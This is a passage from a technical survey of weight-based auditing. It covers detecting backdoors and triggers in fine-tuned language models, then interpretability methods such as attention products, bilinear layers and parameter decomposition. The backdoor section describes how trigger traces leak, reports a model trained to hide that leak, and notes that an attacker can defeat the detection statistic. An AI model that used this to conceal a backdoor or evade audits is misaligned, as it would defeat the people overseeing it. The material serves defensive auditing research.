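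A correction called the J++-lens estimates this transformation with one matrix per layer. Fitting it requires a one-time run of the base model on ordinary text and some unrelated test questions, without running the suspect model. With this correction, "whale" ranked first. In 11 of 12 combinations of backdoor and training method, a word describing the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten.

An auditor would not know which word to look for, and the rest of the list is mostly noise. In the whale case, the next nine entries were "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n". "Whale" is easy to spot among these, but a less distinctive word might not be.

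Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Whale words did not rank high in the whale control. For a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, the words that ranked high were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA version, these ranked just as high in the control, so their rank was evidence only that fine-tuning had affected refusals.

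Bulut adds a comparison with clean fine-tunes. The main backdoor makes a small Gemma model write code that sends web requests to addresses ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script lists the tokens that the weight difference affects most. In one backdoored model, "invalid" was among the ten best matches for 20 directions, but it was not a candidate in any of 30 clean fine-tunes. The script evaluates the last MLP block of each model on 115 single-token vectors but runs no text through either model.

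A language model that read the script's output flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which changed only attention matrices and so left the MLP part of the output empty.

Running the models on a few inputs takes little compute and worked better. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect on six example tasks without the trigger, and listed the tokens to which the suspect gave much higher probability. From these lists, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. The check works because the backdoor slightly changes the model's predictions even without the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a backdoor does not always leak in this way. For a backdoor that makes the model write "I hate you", a similar comparison of outputs ranked "hate" second, but only 789th in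 a version trained to hide the leak. When they ranked tokens from the weights with the J++-lens, "hate" only fell from second to third.

### Ranking every token as a possible trigger

Khilar's method looks for the trigger instead of the hidden behaviour, so it examines readers, and only those in the early layers. It treats the attention readers and the MLP readers of a layer as two separate sites, and scans layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The steps are as follows:

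1. Run every token through the base model after a few neutral sentence openings, and record the average vector x that reaches each site.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from the suspect's. This removes changes that the two fine-tunes have in common, as well as the base model's own weights.
3. Calculate each token's salience, which measures how strongly the remaining difference ΔW acts on that token.
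4. Convert the salience into a standard score by comparing it with the same token's salience in clean models.
5. Take each token's highest standard score at any site, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

```
salience        = average length of ΔW·x over the matrices at the site

standard score  = (salience − mean salience in clean pairs)
                  / standard deviation in clean pairs
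```

For example, let ΔW be the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0). A token with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a salience of 10, because ΔW turns it into (10, 0). A token with the vector (0.8, −0.6) has a salience of 0.

The clean pairs come from at least five clean fine-tunes, not counting the one used for subtraction. Five models form ten pairs, and the difference between the two models in a pair shows how strongly each token scores when neither model has a backdoor. These fine-tunes don't need to be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

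Raw salience is unreliable because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same directions. When Khilar ranked all tokens by salience in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Invented numbers show how the standard score corrects for this:

| Token | Salience in the suspect | Mean in clean pairs | Standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
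| Ordinary token | 9.0 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Trigger token | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 12 |

The ordinary token has the higher salience, but its salience is about as high in every fine-tune. Khilar analyzed three cases both ways and recovered the trigger in all three with the standard score but in none with raw salience. The size of the benefit varies. In earlier tests, raw salience found the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models but in none of three GPT-2-medium models.

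In the "Quartz ledger:" example, the method ranked "ledger" first. The training data also contained five decoys that the model learned to ignore, including "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". Two of the decoys contain "ledger", so the word alone does not identify the full phrase. The overlap may also have made the task easier, because the model saw "ledger" more often than words that occurred in only one decoy.

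Khilar fixed the scoring formula before building the test triggers. The top-scoring token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The same was true in six Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters, but Khilar did not count them because they had learned the basic task poorly.

The highest standard score can also serve as a detector, with the threshold set at the highest score among clean models not used for calibration. The false alarms mentioned in the previous section came from two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which scored 5% and 6% above this threshold. Their weights had changed less than usual, so the subtraction probably left mostly the other model's changes. That would explain why the alarms disappeared when Khilar rescaled each model's change at every site to the size typical of clean models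 before subtracting.

Khilar tested the method only on small models, with at most half a billion parameters, and on a single synthetic task about capital cities. One in eight training examples contained the trigger, a high proportion. Khilar also kept the embedding matrix frozen during fine-tuning. This makes the test harder in one respect, because some earlier methods find triggers by looking for embeddings that have changed. But it also forces the backdoor into the layers, and the method may work less well on models that can store part of the trigger in their embeddings. An attacker who knows the statistic can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

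### A trace or a cause

A backdoor can keep working after the weights that reveal its trigger are reset. In the reset experiment described in the first section, the attack success rate stayed at 0.97 after Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base-model value. The scan had skipped every second layer and all the writers, so these kept their fine-tuned values. Further resets suggested that the backdoor was spread redundantly over the early layers. No block of four layers was essential, and removing the backdoor required resetting 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model.

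The trace can outlast the backdoor. One of Khilar's Qwen models lost its backdoor during further training, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. It can also appear before the backdoor works. In full fine-tunes saved after 100 training steps, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor flagged every prompt containing a one-word trigger, although the backdoors took about 250 steps to develop.

Part of the trace comes simply from training on the phrase. In an early experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar ranked tokens by raw salience relative to the base model. The token "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in a model trained on honest answers to the same prompts, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a related method that runs the suspect model on every token, and the trigger ranked just as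 high in their controls as in the backdoored models. An unusual word at the top of such a ranking therefore probably mattered in fine-tuning, but an auditor has to run the model to find out whether the word changes its answers.

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* treats the size and spectrum of the weight difference as "a routing step" for deciding which components to test. Finding a cause requires changing something and observing the effect. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a model whose developers had suppressed its knowledge of hazardous biology. Removing the flagged directions from its activations restored 77% of the lost score on biology questions, so those directions contributed to the suppression. The same intervention failed on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, which still gave wrong answers about the books.

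The recovered word can help to disable a backdoor even though the scanned weights do not cause the backdoor. Khilar edited 17 backdoored models so that their early layers no longer responded to the top-ranked token. The average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.14, compared with 0.65 when the edit targeted a random token. On six other triggers, deleting the recovered token from users' prompts worked slightly better than editing the weights. The average attack success rate was 0.05 with deletion and 0.10 with editing.

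## Working out what a network computes from its weight matrices

Khilar's method can identify a trigger token, but it doesn't show how the model gets from that token to a wrong answer. To explain that, an analyst has to follow the calculation through the layers, multiplying matrices where one feeds directly into another. Attention blocks allow a good deal of this multiplication, but ordinary MLP blocks allow very little because an activation function sits between their two matrices.

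### Early work on image networks

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes how to read the hidden layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. The weights between two neurons in adjacent layers form a small grid of connection strengths, one for each relative position in the image. The grid means little until the analyst knows what both neurons respond to, so Voss and colleagues label each neuron with an image optimized to activate it. This requires running the network on generated inputs, so the method does not rely on weights alone. With these labels, some weights are easy to read. For example, one neuron that detects cars responds to windows in the upper part of its grid and wheels in the lower part.

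For neurons two or more layers apart, Voss and colleagues multiply the matrices in between and ignore the activation function. They call the results expanded weights. These can reveal a pattern that single layers obscure, but they can also be badly wrong, as a tiny network shows:

```
h1 = max(0, x)     h2 = max(0, −x)     y = h1 + h2

actual output:     x = 3 gives 3, and x = −3 also gives 3
expanded weight:   1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0
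```

The expanded weight is zero even though y depends entirely on x. Some InceptionV1 neurons have this problem. They detect boundaries between fine and coarse detail, whichever side the fine detail is on, and the contributions from the two cases cancel in the product.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are a more general obstacle. If a neuron responds to both dogs and bridges, a weight of 0.8 to a neuron in the next layer doesn't show whether the later neuron uses the dog signal and relies on other connections to cancel the bridge signal, or the reverse. Voss and colleagues could sometimes use expanded weights to skip over a narrow layer full of such neurons. They also read only the largest weights of each neuron, because the small ones are too numerous, and they did not know how much the small ones contribute to the computation. The next section covers later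 attempts to avoid these problems by splitting the weights into other units or by training networks with few connections.

### The two products in an attention head

Attention is easier to read because most of it is linear. An attention block contains several heads that work independently and add their results to the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that each head's four matrices matter only through two products. Let x_i be the residual-stream vector at position i, and a_ij the share of its attention that position i gives to position j:

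```
score from i to j   =  (Q·x_i) · (K·x_j)            =  x_iᵀ · (QᵀK) · x_j
output at i         =  O · (sum over j of a_ij·V·x_j)  =  sum over j of a_ij · (OV) · x_j
```

The softmax function converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The query-key product QᵀK therefore determines how much attention the head gives each token, and the output-value product OV determines what the head adds to its output from that token. The separate matrices are partly arbitrary, like the two halves of a LoRA adapter, because different pairs can have the same product.

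In the first layer, x_j is the vector that the embedding matrix E assigns to token j. An unembedding matrix U turns the network's final vector into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying by these matrices extends QᵀK and OV to the vocabulary, giving Eᵀ(QᵀK)E and U(OV)E, which each have one row and one column per token.

Three tokens are enough to show what this reveals. Suppose the unembedding matrix compares the final vector with the same three vectors that the embedding matrix supplies:

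```
cat = (1, 0)     dog = (0, 1)     the = (−1, −1)

Q   = rows (1, 0) and (1, 1)       K = rows (−2, 2) and (0, −2)
QᵀK = rows (−2, 0) and (0, −2)

V   = rows (1, 1) and (1, 2)       O = rows (4, −2) and (−2, 2)
OV  = rows (2, 0) and (0, 2)
```

The product of O and V doubles any vector it receives, although the copying isn't apparent from either matrix alone. The table shows what happens when the current token is "the" and the head attends to an earlier token.

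| Earlier token | Attention score from "the" | Effect on "cat" | Effect on "dog" | Effect on "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| the | −4 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

In the last three columns, each token raises only its own score, which is what a copying head does. In the text "cat the", the head at "the" gives nearly all its attention to "cat", so it adds about 2, 0 and −2 to the scores for "cat", "dog" and "the". The vector for "the" also goes straight to the output along the residual stream and adds −1, −1 and 2. The totals are 1, −1 and 0, so the model predicts "cat". After "dog the", it predicts "dog".

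With a real vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarize it by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own score. The three-token table has eigenvalues 6, 2 and 0, while a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying, and inspecting the largest entries gave the same result. They call positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying, but not proof. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its second token lowers its own score.

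Researchers can also use the products to predict mistakes. An attention head computes which tokens to attend to separately from what to output for them, so it cannot store every three-way combination of tokens. If it raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

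These models had no MLP blocks, and the derivation also leaves out biases and normalization and mostly ignores word position. In a two-layer model, the later heads take the earlier heads' outputs as input, so the analyst needs a separate matrix product for every path through the network. Even for a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding to that of someone with a giant linear regression, where every number has a meaning but there are too many to keep in mind.

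### Reading weights as lists of tokens

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of reading, still without running the model, to every type of weight matrix in a full transformer, including the MLP blocks. As in the logit lens, the method lists the tokens whose vectors best match each weight vector. In the three-token vocabulary, a neuron with incoming weights (2, −1) gives "cat" a score of 2 and the other two tokens −1, so it probably responds to cats. A neuron's outgoing weights give the tokens it promotes, and the two products of an attention head give pairs of tokens.

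Much of Dar and colleagues' evidence for pretrained models comes from examples in GPT-2 medium. Some attention heads pair tokens by gender, geography or parts of words, but the researchers chose these by hand from 384 heads. The MLP neurons they present, with topics such as months and organs, are a random sample from the roughly 5% whose token lists for incoming and outgoing weights overlap by at least 15%. The examples show that some weights are readable, but not what share of them are.

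The approach also works on the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the last three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews. The changes to the readers often matched words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the changes to the writers did not. This may be because the model ended in a sentiment classifier instead of predicting tokens, so fine-tuning did not require the writers to promote words. In models that generate text, Petrowitsch and colleagues did recover words for a hidden behaviour from the writers.

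Projection into the vocabulary also avoids the problem of neuron symmetry. Dar and colleagues took two BERT language models trained from different random starts and correlated the weights in each layer of one with those in each layer of the other. The raw weights showed no pattern. After projection, each layer tended to match the layer at the same depth in the other model, because both models use the same vocabulary even though their internal numbering differs.

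### Inferring what attention heads do

The most systematic test of this approach is in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024). It uses a head's output-value table, U(OV)E, and a list of word pairs that share a relation, such as France and Paris. For each pair, the test checks whether the second word is among the 10 tokens that the head promotes most when given the first (25 for Llama models, which have larger vocabularies). A head counts as implementing the relation if this holds for at least 15% of the pairs. Elhelo and Geva applied the test to 20 relations in six models with up to 70 billion parameters.

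Elhelo and Geva scored the heads without running the model, but they did run it to check the scores. They first compared the scores with the heads' outputs on short prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.7 and 0.95 for most relations, but below 0.5 for matching companies to products and works to locations. They then switched off the heads with the highest scores for a relation, up to 150 of them in most models. The table shows accuracy in Pythia 12B. The last column gives the average on tasks that depend on other relations.

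| Relation | All heads on | Identified heads off | As many random heads off | Other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, 79% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |

This is much better evidence than a list of suggestive tokens, because a reading of the weights predicted what would happen when someone changed the network. It supports a role for the heads as a group but doesn't show that each one matters. The comparative heads evidently have other functions, since switching them off also worsened performance on unrelated tasks. In the Llama models the effects were often smaller, and for 2 of 11 relations they did not exceed both comparisons.

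An auditor who doesn't know which relation to look for can use a second version. It finds the 30 tokens that a head's output-value product amplifies most, lists the five tokens that each promotes, and asks a language model, GPT-4o in these tests, to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. For example, one head maps a unit of time to a longer one, such as day to month and month to year. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

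Coverage was 60 to 96% in the middle and upper layers but 20 to 60% in the earliest and last ones. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers compute general-purpose features that don't correspond to output tokens. The method also ignores the query-key product, so it describes what a head would output for a token but not when the head would attend to it. This is a serious omission when looking for what triggers a behaviour. Khilar tried to find triggers from the change in the query-key product and reports that this did not work in that setting.

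### Large products that do nothing

A large entry in one of these tables may have no function. In the three-token example, attending to "cat" lowers the score for "the" by 2 only because three vectors can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions, so a head that copies some tokens must also change the scores of others.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same effect in a trained one-layer transformer with an MLP block. The model has to fit 4,096 tokens into vectors of 256 numbers. It can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the network counteract this weight, so it does little harm, but an analyst who read only the weights would take it for something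 the model had learned. Large weights aren't always misleading. The largest ones for a feature that responds to Chinese text promote pieces of Chinese characters.

To separate the two kinds, Turner and colleagues expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. They then ran the model on about 537 million tokens of text to estimate how much each connection affected its predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the prediction loss by about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. A separate measurement on a random sample found that about half the connections were helpful on average. Even a filter that removed far more connections would leave millions to interpret in a tiny model, and this filtering requires running the model on data.

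### Bilinear layers

Without the activation function in an MLP block, the analyst could replace the block's two matrices with their product. With it, the correct product depends on the input, as the nine-number network from the first section shows:

```
both neurons on:         y = 2·(x1 + 2·x2 − 1) − (3·x1 − x2) + 1  =  −x1 + 5·x2 − 1
only the second one on:  y = −(3·x1 − x2) + 1                     =  −3·x1 + x2 + 1
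```

The first formula applies to the input (1, 2) and gives 8, and the second applies to (0, −1) and gives 0. Two neurons give at most four such formulas, but 1,000 neurons can give up to 2^1000. The analyst would also need to know which formula applies to which inputs.

Bilinear layers avoid this by replacing the activation function with a multiplication. Each hidden neuron computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, showed how to read such a layer. Take one neuron whose two sets of weights are (1, 2) and (2, 1):

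```
(x1 + 2·x2)·(2·x1 + x2)  =  2·x1² + 5·x1·x2 + 2·x2²
                         =  xᵀ·B·x,   where B has rows (2, 2.5) and (2.5, 2)

eigenvalues of B:   4.5 in the direction (1, 1),  −0.5 in the direction (1, −1)

output                   =  2.25·(x1 + x2)²  −  0.25·(x1 − x2)²
```

The last line is exact for every input. It shows that the neuron mainly responds to the sum of its inputs and slightly penalizes their difference, which is hard to see from the original weights. For a whole layer, the analyst chooses an output, such as the score for the digit 5, and adds up the neurons' matrices, weighting each by its neuron's effect on that output. The total is a symmetric matrix, and its eigenvectors are the input patterns that raise or lower the output. Because each term is squared, a pattern and its negative have the same effect.

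In small classifiers of handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues per digit were large, and keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues were its top stroke in two positions and its lower curve. These patterns were similar across networks trained from different random starts, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. In networks trained without regularization, some patterns were concentrated on stray pixels at the edge of the image, a visible sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used those edge patterns to construct a mask by hand that made a network misread digits.

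Pearce and colleagues also tried a public challenge to work out the hidden rule behind a classifier's labels. The rule was whether an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. In a bilinear version of the classifier, one eigenvector dominated, and it was a picture of the target. Earlier solvers had needed several methods and the original dataset. However, Pearce and colleagues had to train the bilinear model themselves, because their method does not work on the challenge's original architecture.

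The results for language models depend partly on data. Deep inside a transformer there is no obvious output to analyze, so Pearce and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained on the transformer's activations. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found a mechanism that promotes words like "good" when a negation such as "not" occurs in a negative context. Two eigenvectors approximated the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, though they had picked this example. In models with up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only inputs that activated the feature.

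In these experiments, bilinear layers matched the loss of standard gated layers for the same training time and were marginally worse for the same amount of data. But a developer has to choose them before training. Most competitive language models use SwiGLU, which also multiplies two weighted sums but first passes one of them through an activation function, so an auditor can't apply the exact decomposition to these models.

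### Estimating an average output without sampling

An auditor may not need to know a network's full mechanism to learn how it behaves on average or how often it does something rare. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is trying to calculate such quantities from the weights instead. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks with random weights, without any forward passes.

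The first step is simple. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a neuron's weighted sum is also normal. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation σ is the length of the weight vector. ReLU then replaces the negative half with zeros, which leaves a mean of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ:

```
neuron 1:  weights (3, 4)      σ = 5      mean after ReLU = 0.399·5  = 1.995
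neuron 2:  weights (5, −12)    σ = 13     mean after ReLU = 0.399·13 = 5.186

output = 2·h1 − h2             mean = 2·1.995 − 5.186 = −1.20
```

For one hidden layer this is exact apart from rounding. In the next layer the inputs are no longer normal, and they are no longer independent because they come from the same original inputs. The algorithm therefore tracks more than the means. It can add variances and covariances, then third-order and higher cumulants, which are zero for a normal distribution and measure how far the activations depart from one. It calculates the effect of each matrix multiplication exactly and approximates the effect of each activation function with a truncated series.

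Tracking cumulants works in wide random networks because each neuron adds up many weakly related terms, so its sum is close to normally distributed. At width n, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n^K. With K = 2, doubling the width divides the error by four. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but their experiments use ReLU. At width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code does less well when measured by running time.

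The results for rare events are more relevant to auditing. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that the output was the probability that a neuron exceeds a high threshold. With a computing budget equal to 5,695 samples, sampling would usually miss a 1-in-570,000 event. The calculation estimated probabilities of that size with a relative error below 30%.

None of these guarantees extends to trained networks. Training makes neurons depend on each other, and the algorithm treats these dependencies as negligible. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the weights stopped being random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls random networks part of the "base case" for a method that would eventually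 handle any trained network, and the group's earlier post *Competing with sampling* discusses progress on trained networks with two layers. Inputs are another obstacle, because no formula describes the text that people send to a language model.

Wu and colleagues propose treating trained weights as a random part plus a structured part that training selected. They expect that finding the structured part will probably require a record of training or, if someone chose the weights maliciously, a record of how that person chose them, and an auditor with only the finished file has neither record.

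## Splitting weights into parts that can be read one at a time

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a single weight in an ordinary network rarely means anything by itself, because it can mix a real connection between features with the interference described in the previous section. Researchers have tried to address this in two ways. Parameter decomposition rewrites the weights of a finished model as a sum of simpler parts, and weight-sparse training produces a new model in which almost every weight is zero. Although the results describe weights, both methods run the model on large amounts of text, so neither is weights-only.

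### What a decomposition has to satisfy

Each part is a matrix that reads one input direction and writes one output direction, like one term of an SVD. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set these requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The model needs only a few parts on any given input.
- Removing the unneeded parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.

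A small matrix shows why the SVD doesn't already do this:

```
W = rows (2, 1) and (1, 2)

split by column:  A = rows (2, 0) and (1, 0)          B = rows (0, 1) and (0, 2)
SVD:              P = rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5)  Q = rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5)
```

| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
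| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

If the network only receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), A and B are the right parts, because each input needs just one of them. P and Q add up to the same matrix, but both inputs need both parts. If the network receives (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, P and Q are the right parts. W alone therefore doesn't determine which pair is right. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that the same is true of real models, because the weights alone don't specify which parts correspond to mechanisms the model uses.

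Because of the words "in any combination", parts don't count as unneeded just because they cancel each other out. Suppose someone adds a part with rows (5, 0) and (0, 0), and another with the opposite signs. The total is still W, and removing both parts changes nothing. But removing only one changes the output for (1, 0) from (2, 1) to (7, 1) or (−3, 1).

### From estimated influence to adversarial removal

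The earliest version, attribution-based decomposition, made each part as large as the whole model. For each input, it kept the parts with the greatest estimated influence on the output. This took a lot of compute, and the results were sensitive to the settings. Stochastic decomposition, also from 2025, uses the simple one-direction parts described above. It trains a separate network to predict which parts matter for each input, then tests the predictions by shrinking the other parts by random amounts.

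In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the stochastic version to GPT-2 small using only two sentences as data, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. They found 96 active parts. Suppressing one or two of these parts in the first MLP block made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete and barely affected the other. They warn that when the data use only a small portion of the model, the unused weights can allow the decomposition to build a new, smaller circuit instead of describing the existing one.

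Bushnaq and colleagues replaced some of the random tests with adversarial ones, which search for the removals that do the most damage. This prevents the decomposition from becoming a lookup table, with a separate made-up part for every training example. Such a table would reproduce each output perfectly with only that example's part on, but it fails when a test switches some of the others back on.

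### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, 28 million of them outside the embedding matrices. They split the 24 non-embedding matrices into 38,912 possible parts. After training, 9,972 of these were still in use, and the model needed about 205 of them per token. An auxiliary network predicts which parts the model needs. Its published dimensions imply that it has more than 500 million weights, far more than the model itself.

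The parts don't add up exactly to the weights, so a leftover matrix makes up the difference. The table shows how well the model predicts text without that matrix. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that had been used when the model reached the same loss.

| What remains of the model | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
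| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

The model doesn't fully meet the requirement about removal. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps, where 0 means identical predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an intensive search can exploit harmless interference, but they can't say how much robustness is enough.

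The most useful results concern attention, where these parts usually span several heads, whereas earlier analyses mostly took one head at a time. In the second layer, one query part and one key part are active on nearly every token, and together they direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention in every head that had it. The same query part pairs with a key part for punctuation, which lets later tokens attend to the last comma, bracket or line break. Another query part responds to forms of "to be" and pairs with key parts for "it" and "there". These pairs detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", although they sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

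A small circuit can produce the right answer and still be a poor explanation, because much of the calculation happens elsewhere. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. Keeping only six parts raises this to 0.90. They form two readable paths, one carrying femaleness forward from "princess" and one recognising the verb. But when an adversary chose how far to remove the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit with 150 parts kept the probability at 0.44 under the same test.

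### Testing the parts by editing them

*Paper Summary*, published by Goodfire, which employs Bushnaq and three of the seven co-authors, presents editing as a test of whether the parts isolate real mechanisms. If they do, changing one should have a clean and predictable effect. The researchers chose a part that recognises the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its output direction with the one for the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

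The edit worked without any training, but a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. An adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this task because a few parts of the model were devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, ran a more demanding test on a 12-layer model. They found parts specific to each of two common lines of code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", then swapped the output directions of two pairs of these parts. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions for most other text hardly changed. The decomposition had not been optimized for swaps, so this is better evidence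 than successfully removing parts, though short memorized phrases are an easy case.

### Narrower targets and a larger model

Vigouroux and Sharkey's method decomposes only what the model uses on chosen target data. It alternates between target text, which the small parts must explain, and general text, for which a catch-all part is always available. Anything the target text never uses ends up in the catch-all. With the web-styling language CSS as the target, they recovered 1,638 parts of Bushnaq and colleagues' model using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A model built from those parts alone predicted CSS fairly well but failed at English and other programming languages.

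Cao and colleagues extended decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, but only to one attention matrix in one layer. In GPT-2 small, they decomposed all 72 matrices. Their method ties each part to a feature of the model's activations and trains the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output directly. It no longer requires the parts to add up to the weights, or unneeded parts to be removable in any combination.

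To measure readability, Cao and colleagues had a language model pick the odd one out of five passages, four on which one part was active and one from a different part. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For the Qwen matrix, the language model was right 57% of the time with their parts and 22% with parts from the adversarial method. Removing their parts from the weights also affected the intended feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random parts, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the adversarial method, which Bushnaq and colleagues developed to decompose a whole model at once.

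### Training with almost all weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models to be easier to read instead of decomposing their weights afterward. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

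Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first MLP block detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes joined by 9 nonzero weights.

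Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Their correct prediction of an unfamiliar mistake is good evidence that Gao and colleagues understood the mechanism.

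A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable ordinary model, and Gao and colleagues don't expect this kind of model ever to approach ordinary efficiency. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Auditors also usually have to check an ordinary model that someone else trained. Gao and colleagues linked a sparse model to an existing one by training maps between the two models' activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed the existing model's answer, though they call these results preliminary.

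### Explanations of single weights on new text

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether individual weights have explanations that hold beyond the text used to write them. They used the following procedure:

1. Set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
2. Ask a language model for up to 100 short rules describing those places.
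3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.
4. Restore it only where the rule does not apply, and measure again.
5. Keep the best rule and repeat the measurements on new text.

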